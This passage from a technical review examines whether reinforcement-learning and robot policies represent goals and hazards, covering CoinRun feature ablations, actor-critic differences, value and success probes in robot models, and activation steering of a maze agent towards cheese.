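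The features were this clear only when the training levels were varied. Hilton and colleagues found that networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for networks trained on 100,000. The critic's estimate in a 100-level network rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features in the 100-level networks as interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for 100,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features form only for things that vary in training, but call this "highly unproven". If they are right, hazards should be easier to find than the goal in a CoinRun network, because only the hazards varied in position.

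### Making the agent blind to a hazard

Hilton and colleagues checked their labels by editing the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen feature. If *v* is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, the edit replaces the activations *a* at each position with *a* − (*a*·*v*)*v*/|*v*|², which removes the part of *a* along *v*. They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. The last row of the table gives the invisible-buzzsaw test for comparison.

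| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mostly affected its intended hazard. The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around. Neither edit made the agent completely blind to its intended hazard. The buzzsaw edit raised the failure rate only about 39% as much as making buzzsaws invisible did, and repeating the procedure could not raise this above about 50% without damaging other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

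These results are good evidence of hazard avoidance, if it is defined by what changes the agent's actions. Hilton and colleagues found the buzzsaw feature by studying the critic, but the actor shares this layer, so the edit could also change the actor's moves and therefore the failure rates. The results don't show why the agent dodges buzzsaws, because hitting one also stops it from moving further right.

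Hilton and colleagues' results leave open whether the coin affected the agent's moves, because attribution alone can't show this and they didn't report an edit that removed the coin feature. The team that later moved the coin in CoinRun also tested Hilton and colleagues' published network on its modified levels. The agent ran past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into the coin. The network's policy therefore largely ignored coins, even though coins seemed to raise its value estimates.

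When the same team repeated the attribution on the modified levels, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and no feature responded to coins independently of their surroundings. Part of this change may be due to the modified levels coming from a slightly different version of the game, which lacked the small squares that show the agent's speed in the corner of the screen.

### A critic that valued the wall

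Langosco and colleagues tested the critic of their own CoinRun network more directly. They compared its average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The researchers also made attribution maps from the gradient of the critic's output. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. But the signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value estimate, so the researchers relied only on the size of each effect. They concluded that the maps alone could not rule out some influence from the coin. The comparison with and without coins is better evidence because it changes whether a coin is present.

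When the end wall was permeable, the actor did not follow the critic's value estimate. The estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that moved to keep the estimate high would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept running right in all 114 cases.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. Predicting the policy's behavior from the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer, even though the actor and critic shared most of their network.

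The critic's high value estimates near the wall don't by themselves show that the agent seeks the wall. A critic is trained to predict reward, and during training an agent next to that wall was about to get the coin, so a high estimate was correct. Langosco and colleagues point out that, because the critic doesn't choose the moves, an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

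### Why the two can differ

The actor chooses actions and the critic predicts future reward, so they need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs information only about whether the current part is defective. The critic also needs the number of parts left, because the total reward still to come depends on it.

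To measure this, Garcin and colleagues trained agents with separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun. They then estimated how much information each network's features carried about various quantities and compared the results with those for a single shared network.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
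| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action just taken | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features carried more information than the actor's about which level the agent was in, and less about what the agent was doing. A critic that recognises individual levels can predict reward well in training without responding to the objects that produce it. Its value estimates could then mislead a researcher about the role of those objects, especially on new levels.

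The value row is more surprising, because the separate actor also carried more information about value than the shared network did. An actor has no value output, but its features can still predict value well. A researcher might therefore be able to look for a value estimate in the policy itself, without using the critic.

### Looking for value inside the policy

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, tried this with agents that play Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent with separate networks for the actor and critic. They wanted a method that needed no examples of the right answer, so they used the symmetry of the game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If *s* is the game from one player's side and *s*′ is the same moment from the other's, a value estimate *f* should satisfy *f*(*s*) = −*f*(*s*′). They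 trained a probe to minimise

(*f*(*s*) + *f*(*s*′))² + α[(1 − |*f*(*s*)|)² + (1 − |*f*(*s*′)|)²].

The first term enforces the symmetry. The second pushes the estimates towards 1 or −1, so that the probe can't satisfy the first by always outputting zero. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

This probe found the value in the critic's network, mainly in its later layers. In the policy network, it found which side of the court the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features also change sign when the players swap places, so they satisfy the formula just as well as value does. Dumas and colleagues could recover value from the policy only by training a probe on the critic's outputs. Such a probe may find only something that correlates with the critic's estimate, such as the ball's position.

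The study was an early exploration, and its results are weak evidence either way. Dumas and colleagues did not measure their probes' accuracy. The critic was also a poor standard, since its estimate stayed about even until the ball had passed a player.

Researchers have had more success predicting reward from the internal states of language models. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that a small probe on these states predicted a prompt's expected reward about as well as a separate critic, and often better. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose its answers.

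### Robot policies that were never trained on reward

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so they have no critic and are not trained to estimate success. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could find such an estimate anyway.

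They collected 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed runs on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate. In a successful run of *T* steps, the target for step *t* was 0.99^(*T*−1−*t*), which rose to 1 as the robot finished. In a failed run, the target was 0 at every step. They then fitted linear probes to predict these targets from the features of several robot policies and, for comparison, from features from other sources.

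The table gives the probes' R², the share of the variation in the target that they explained. A probe with an R² of zero does no better than always guessing the average. The first column is for new runs of tasks in the probe's training data, and the second is for tasks absent from it. Each figure is for the best layer or feature in its family.

| Source of features | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
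| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the run | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Identity of the task | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores across models as evidence that the result is not specific to one policy. But DINOv2 and CLIP, which have never controlled a robot, score almost as well as the best policies. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be the scene's appearance. A probe on any good image model could predict success from a plate near its target, whatever the robot is pursuing.

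The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations: that the probe was only detecting which task the robot was doing, since some tasks are easier, or that it was only tracking elapsed time. They compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step, with targets at least 0.2 apart. The main Pi0.5 probe ranked 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and shuffling the labels reduced this to 50.1%. The average was 92.2% across ten runs with different layers, targets and random seeds.

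A more revealing test changed the instruction but kept the image fixed. If the probe measured progress towards the instructed goal, its score should usually fall when the instruction no longer matched what the robot had been doing. The score was higher with the original instruction in only 53.7% of pairs. The average difference was inconsistent, at +0.12 for one probe and −0.08 and −0.02 for two others. Changing the instruction changed the scores, but not reliably in the expected direction, so the probe's score is poor evidence that the policy pursues the instructed goal.

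The signal also failed to carry over to new tasks on other benchmarks. On RobotWin, Pi0.5 probes had an R² of 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.85 on new ones, which is much worse than guessing the average. On CALVIN, the R² of OpenVLA probes fell from 0.30 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new ones.

### Using the probe to choose actions

Zhang and colleagues next used the probe to choose actions for Pi0.5. At each decision, the policy proposed 16 possible action sequences. A simulator ran the first five actions of each, and the probe scored the result. The robot carried out the five actions with the best score. The researchers compared this method with picking one of the 16 at random and with the policy's usual method of taking its single preferred sequence.

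| Task | Usual method | Random choice | Probe and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

Success rose on two of the three tasks, but the selection rule used both the probe and the simulator. If any sequences completed the task in the simulator, the rule used the probe to choose among those that did. Otherwise it added the probe's score to the simulator's reward. The main comparison had no version that used the simulator without the probe, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the probe. On the plate task, some of the gain over the usual method came from sampling alone, since random choice also helped.

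Even if the gain came entirely from the probe, it would not show that Pi0.5 itself uses this information, because the researchers connected the probe to the choice of action from outside the policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy's own decisions don't fully use the signal, which would explain why adding it could help.

### Does "will fail" mean danger or a missed goal?

A critic's value estimate can fall because a hazard is near or because the goal has become harder to reach. Both reduce the expected reward, so the estimate alone doesn't show which has happened. Using separate critics for gains and penalties distinguishes the two causes during training, but a probe for success or failure combines them again.

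Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied 500 runs of OpenVLA on ten simulated household tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. Every failure was a timeout after 520 steps, so "will fail" meant that the robot would not finish in time. No run ended because the robot hit something dangerous, so a probe trained on these runs could not have learned to predict that outcome.

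The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from these features, averaged over the last 40 steps. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81, meaning it had an 81% probability of giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Chance is 0.5. Classifying from the original activations worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.80.

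Rogers and colleagues tested whether the classifier could warn of failure while there was still time to act. They restored the simulator to earlier moments and reran the policy four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Before that point, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it caught 88% of failures in time but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful runs. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced false alarms to 14% of successful runs, but the classifier then caught only 33% of failures in time.

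Part of this performance may come from recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. The baseline accounted for elapsed time but not for the task. For three of the five features most strongly linked to failure, the top 30 runs all came from the moka pot task. Runs of that task usually fail, so these features could be linked to failure whatever they represent.

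One feature looked more informative because the robot failed in 29 of the 30 runs where the feature was strongest, and those runs covered four tasks. The feature was often active when the robot stalled beside a moka pot, but in another task it was active when the robot held a mug near a microwave. Rogers and colleagues call such features markers of failure rather than causes.

Other failure detectors have similar limits. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, blocked part of the robot's view, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, their probe picked out the steps shortly before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. The AUROC fell to 0.689 on failures caused by a shaking camera, and the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per ordinary run with a clear view. *SAFE* (2025) trains its detector on whole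 runs labelled as successes or failures, so its labels don't distinguish danger from a missed goal either.

The mix of failures also depends on the navigation system. *NavWAM* (2026) compared three systems on the same 24 journeys and sorted their failures into drift, where the robot stopped or wandered off, and collision, where it hit something or an operator stopped it for safety. The first system had 13 drifts and 7 collisions, the second had 3 and 7, and the third had 3 and 2. A failure detector would learn mostly about missed goals from the first system and mostly about hazards from the second, but it would output a "risk of failure" in both cases.

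A robot can also complete its task dangerously. *SafeStage* (2026) calls this "unsafe success" and scores safety separately from completion. A probe trained only on completion would learn to give such runs a high value. To tell hazard avoidance apart from goal pursuit, researchers would at least have to label hazards and missed goals separately. They would then have to check that the hazard score changes when they move the hazard and that the goal score changes when they move the goal.

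Even an accurate hazard probe might be of little use for predicting a robot's movements. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), a linear probe on part of a robot policy was 61.7% accurate at identifying which of 18 obstacles was present, compared with under 6% for uniform guessing. But the robot's movements did not reliably reflect which obstacle it was.

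### Stories that saliency maps don't test

Saliency maps raise a similar problem, because people can infer a plausible motive from them without testing it. Atrey and colleagues, whose Amidar test found that saliency did not track how close enemies were, tested two other such explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball through it. A saliency map seemed to support this by highlighting the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not follow it consistently and depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

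In Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The saliency hardly changed, but the agent's results worsened by different amounts, usually because it died earlier. The maps therefore highlighted something that affected the agent's behaviour but did not show how it did so.

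Most saliency methods blur, mask or recolour pixels, which can create images that the game would never produce. The network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it normally plays. Attribution that scales activations up from zero has a similar weakness, because the intermediate activations may not match those produced by any real frame.

In Pong, maps of what an agent relied on showed the right objects but suggested the wrong reason. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes maps that highlight the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were aiming the ball past its opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. The opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions had a correlation of 0.996, so the agent had apparently learned to locate the ball from the opponent's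 position.

A saliency map of the critic may also be a poor guide to the actor for technical reasons. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) found that the accuracy of saliency methods differed considerably between explaining the value of a state and explaining the values of individual actions. Saliency maps are still common, and according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make them for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

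Hilton and colleagues edited the network and counted the deaths that followed, which answers this objection for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies but not for coins. Langosco and colleagues answer it for the critic by comparing images with and without the coin, and for the actor by making the wall permeable. Among the robot studies, Zhang and colleagues came closest by changing the instruction, but they measured the probe's score rather than the robot's movements. Rogers and colleagues replayed runs from earlier moments to see whether the robot could still recover. They did not change the features linked to failure, so we don't know whether the robot would have behaved differently without them.

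## Can a goal be located and changed inside a policy network?

Researchers have located and changed one goal in one network, with partial success. Mini and colleagues found activations in a maze-solving policy that track the position of the cheese, and they could often send the agent somewhere else by changing them. Because they edited the policy itself and recorded its moves, their results are direct evidence about whether the policy pursues the cheese.

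The network is one that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese near the top right corner. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner.

### What decides between the cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to each target, and the two paths part at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model given three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

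- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each of these grew. The effect of the last one, straight-line distance, is odd because walls make it a poor guide to how long the walk will take. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing the cheese close by triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is thin, since dropping that distance from the model lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, and the distance's weight was zero or had the opposite sign in 4 of the 13 networks they checked.

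The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%. The cheese was always near the corner in training, so the agent may respond to it mainly when it is in similar places.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues compared these grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places, and picked out by eye 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position.

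They then tested whether the policy uses these channels by replacing their activations with ones from other mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Even a perfect edit would not change the action every time, because two cheese positions can call for the same first step and because this agent often ignores real cheese. The agent tended to go to the imported cheese position if it was near the corner, but if it was far away, the agent tended to go to the corner instead, as it does with real cheese.

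Another experiment measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. As a control, it compared the cheese channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a clear difference only for the cheese channels. But about 70% of their effect occurs even when the cheese hasn't moved, so they must carry other information too. Mini and colleagues concede that the effect is weaker than they would expect if the channels held only the cheese's position. The percentages are small partly because most squares in a maze are corridors with only one sensible move.

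### Redirecting the agent by hand

The single activation that Mini and colleagues raised by hand was in one of these channels, number 55. They set it to +5.5, and the agent sometimes ignored real cheese to reach the matching part of the maze. To measure how well this works, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated a score for each square:

(π(*a*₁|*s*₁) × π(*a*₂|*s*₂) × … × π(*a*_t|*s*_t))^(1/*t*)

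This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the *t* moves on the direct path to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing one activation in each of the eleven channels gave 0.695. Both scores are modest, since on a ten-step path they correspond to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking straight to the square without a wrong move.

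The edits worked worst for squares far from the route between the starting point and the top right corner. One member of the team guessed that the edits could redirect the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

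*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) describes a test that could measure how much of the cheese's influence on the agent the eleven channels account for. The paper distinguishes controlling a behaviour through a feature from showing that the model ordinarily uses that feature. In the test, called downstream rescue, an experimenter makes a change early in the network's processing that alters both the feature and the behaviour, then restores only the feature at a later point and measures how much of the behaviour returns. In the maze, the experimenter would erase the cheese from the image, give the eleven channels the values they had when it was there, and count how often the agent went to where the cheese had been. If it went half as often as with real cheese, the channels would account for roughly half of the cheese's influence.

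Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent moved made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese in 100 test mazes, but adding it had no effect. They built a "top-right vector" in a similar way, using a maze altered so that its path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

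Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same family of agents and found that the agent headed for the corner even in a maze with no cheese. In an earlier layer than the one Mini and colleagues edited, they found several channels that were active near the agent but none that was active only at the cheese. In one maze, a saliency map strongly highlighted the cheese while the agent moved in the opposite direction. When they started the agent in the corner, it gave less than a 10% probability to the move that led to the cheese, which suggests that it wasn't going to the corner as a step toward the cheese. They tried only a few mazes, so these results are better treated as examples than as measurements.

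### A belief about the cheese, or a motive to reach it?

When Mini's team first described this work online, a reader objected that channel 55 might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would redirect the agent just as well as changing its motive.

One researcher replied that the "motivation" to seek cheese is just the set of computations that draws the agent towards a target, including the part that holds the target's location. On this view, any motive consists of steps that don't look like motives. Another added that the channels seem to start slightly different computations, each encouraging pursuit under slightly different conditions. The reader accepted that motives must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, which could turn the same belief into many different plans. The first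 researcher agreed.

The reply establishes goal pursuit if pursuit is defined by what changes the actions, since the agent's moves depend on the cheese's position and these channels carry some of that dependence. It does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance, because a record of where an object is would be equally useful for approaching it and for staying away from it.

Some of the evidence favours the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although not in every maze. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. If the vector represented how strongly the agent desires cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should strengthen the agent's pursuit of cheese, unless that pursuit was already as strong as it could be.

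An experiment on robots shows how to tell a changed goal from a changed movement. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers told a robot to pick up a banana and edited its activations to make it pick up an apple instead. Some edits changed which object the model treated as the target, and others changed where it located the target. The researchers tested the edits to the target's identity on a mirrored layout, with the banana and apple swapped. An edit that makes the apple the target should send the robot to the apple in both layouts. If the edit only makes the robot reach left, where the apple was originally, the robot should go to the banana in the mirrored layout.

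Researchers can also hold the location fixed and vary the need. *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (2025) studies simulated foragers with an internal store of resources. Two of the hidden units examined changed as the store ran low, while another stayed the same. Fixing the two need-sensitive units by hand made the forager begin its approach earlier. The target's location had not changed, so this edit looks much more like a change of motive.

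A version for the maze would need a new agent, trained in mazes where the floor's colour indicates whether the cheese brings a reward or a penalty. The experimenter would then edit the cheese channels as if there were cheese at the end of an empty corridor. If the channels encode where the cheese is, the agent should approach that spot on one colour of floor and avoid it on the other, whereas if they encode a tendency to move towards a place, it should approach on both. The existing network can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because cheese never brought a penalty in its training.

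### Agents with more than one goal

The method has worked less well in agents that have more varied tasks. Craftax is a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters on the game for a billion steps, then fitted linear probes to predict which goal the agent was pursuing at each moment. The probes were accurate, but so were probes fitted to the agent's raw observations. What the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make its next task obvious, so the probes' accuracy was not evidence that the agent represented a goal. Steering along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

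Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy. They interpret the transplanted weights as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no general planner that they could redirect to a new goal. But the result is ambiguous, because the extra training may have installed a new habit with little change to the network instead of adjusting a goal the agent already had.

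Another agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, each opening a lock, and then reach a gem. When researchers removed the locks and put the keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, though the researchers had expected separate channels for each object, like the cheese channels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

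These channels marked places that the agent still had to visit with strongly negative activations. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. Adding a constant probably works because it makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. The large offsets may push activations outside their usual range, but an edit that avoided this problem also worked. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, a value the network often produces itself, the agent always went to the fourth arm.

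The agent also avoided a zeroed arm whichever object was in it. The edit had only removed the mark that made the arm worth visiting, so an agent can avoid a place without representing anything bad about it. Someone who saw only the agent's moves might wrongly conclude that it had detected a hazard.

### What a language model's activations reveal about a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for the same kind of information in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose attraction to useless keys they had measured. The model receives the whole grid as text, writes out its reasoning and then gives its next move. They recorded activations just before and just after the reasoning, and trained a probe on them to predict, for any pair of coordinates, whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

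On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified only 39.1% of cells correctly, while a small neural network used as a probe classified 75.7% correctly. The neural probe found the goal's cell 83–99% of the time and the agent's 72–100% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells. When limited to one cell each for the goal and agent, it was off by less than two steps on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. It was worse at finding walls, the closest thing to hazards in these grids.

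After the reasoning, the accuracy of this map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode.

| Decoded from activations | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | About 75% | About 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Average error in distance to the goal | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

Before the model began reasoning, a decoder recovered its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. By the end of the reasoning, the model has nearly always settled on its next move, but the decoder still misses it a third of the time (random guessing would be right 25% of the time). Failing to decode a plan is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

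Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is suggestive, but if the decoded map puts the goal slightly out of place, some wrong moves will look right by chance. Overall, the real grid accounted for about 87% of the model's moves, compared with 82.5% for the decoded map.

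In a resampling test, the researchers took pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and replaced activations from one grid with those from the other. None of 456 single-layer replacements changed the model's move, even at the text positions that described the moved object. Replacing activations in all layers at once always changed the move, but doing that for the text of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid. The goal's position can be read from one layer, but nobody has found a small set of activations in this model that does what the cheese channels do in the maze network.

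### Foragers that face food and predators

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that must find food while avoiding predators that can kill them. They trained the agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 world based on Craftax. The agent sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and escape predators that chase it on sight. Its reward at each step is

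0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)).

The reward is 0.5 when all four levels are above 5 and −0.3 when all are below. Predators affect the reward only indirectly, because they reduce the agent's health and can end the episode.

A linear decoder reading the policy's 512 memory units could recover the agent's position, relative to where it started, up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a shorter account of the work, calls this "a strong indicator of planning". But the decoding worked only in agents that were also trained to report their current position. An agent that makes regular rounds of the same food patches also has a fairly predictable future position whether or not it plans, so the result doesn't establish that the agent chooses its route by looking ahead.

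The evidence about predators comes from behaviour. The researchers modelled which known food patch an agent would return to, using its history with each patch 50 steps before it ate. Agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows and avoided those where they had met more predators. A single policy therefore seems to respond to both the goal and the hazard, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not move any predators to test this. The published decoding covers the agent's position, not the predators'. The researchers logged the network's activity alongside events in the world, so one could look for a memory of where predators had been and test whether erasing it makes the agent return to dangerous patches.

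### Has anyone edited a hazard in the same way?

No one seems to have published an experiment that moves a hazard inside a policy, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. Hilton and colleagues made their CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws, which removes a hazard rather than moving it.

The nearest case is *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025), which modifies the activations of a policy trained to fly eight small drones around a cluttered room, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and near misses. One of the policy's layers has separate groups of activations for the drone's own motion, its neighbours and nearby obstacles. When a classifier detects signs of a coming collision in these activations, a second network predicts what they would be ten steps later on a course that ends in a crash. The predicted values then replace the current ones for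 neighbours and obstacles. This is meant to make the policy react as though the danger were greater than it is.

In 2,600 set-ups where the original policy crashed at least once, total collisions fell from 5,623 to 583, and the share of drones that reached their goals without a collision rose from 58% to 64%. Because the set-ups were chosen for those crashes, even a random disturbance might have avoided some of them. But the improvement persisted when the researchers added random noise to the simulator and averaged over ten runs. Other versions of the edit made the policy much worse. Replacing the activations for the drone's own motion as well led to 67,951 collisions, and predicting 30 steps ahead led to 60,547.

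These results show that the drones' movements, including avoidance, depend on the edited activations. They don't show that the policy represents risk. An obstacle looks closer ten steps before a crash than twenty steps before, so the edit may simply make the policy treat obstacles as nearer than they are, which would be a change in belief rather than motive.

A simpler version of the edit copied activations from recorded flights that had ended in crashes, which reduced collisions to 2,678. This is a form of resampling, because the network itself had produced the replacement values. However, Das and colleagues chose them for their similarity to the current activations, not to put the obstacle in a different place. One could test the effect of moving the obstacle by taking the obstacle activations from a drone with a pillar on its left and giving them to a drone with a pillar on its right.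 The policy receives obstacles as a separate input, so this swap would differ little from changing that input directly. The test would be more informative in a network that has to find hazards in an image.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) takes a related approach, using probes of the robots' behaviour to select a few internal features and then editing them while the policy's weights stay fixed. It also aims to steer the robots, which doesn't require knowing whether a feature represents a hazard's location.

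### A resampling test for hazards

The cheese experiment would need a maze with a loop to test hazard avoidance. In a maze without loops, only one path leads to the cheese, so the agent can't avoid a pit on that path and still reach the cheese. If two routes of equal length led to the cheese and one had a pit, a competent agent would take the other.

The experimenter would first move the real pit from one route to the other and keep only the mazes in which this changes the agent's choice. In a separate set of mazes, they would look for channels whose values track the pit's position. Then, with the real pit on the left route, they would replace those channels' values twice, once with values from a maze with the pit in the same place and once with values from a maze with the pit on the right. They would repeat both replacements with randomly chosen channels.

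| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The agent switches to the left route only when the imported pit is on the right | The policy uses these channels to avoid the pit |
| The agent switches about equally often with either imported position | The channels carry other information, or the edit disrupts the network |
| The agent never switches | The policy gets the pit's position by some other path through the network |
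| Random channels have the same effect as the pit channels | The experimenter has found nothing specific to the pit |

The clearest outcome would be an agent that walks into the real pit while avoiding the imported one. The experimenter should count only switches away from the imported pit, since a damaged network could change its move in any direction. The percentages would not be comparable with the 40% for cheese, because a goal can affect the choice at every junction, while a pit matters only when it is on or near the agent's route.

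The experimenter would then repeat the test without the cheese, in case the agent avoids the pit only because it is between the agent and the cheese. If the agent still turned away from the imported pit, the pit could be in the way of another destination, such as the corner where the maze agent goes when there is no cheese. The experimenter would therefore also have to check where the agent was heading.

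The agent that avoided zeroed arms suggests one more control. An edit can repel an agent by making a place look unfamiliar or not worth visiting, with no hazard involved. The experimenter could train the agent in mazes that also contain a harmless object, such as a painted tile, and import its position in the same way. If the imaginary tile repelled the agent as much as the imaginary pit did, editing the channels would not provide evidence of hazard avoidance.

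## Do reward and penalty leave separate traces in a language model?

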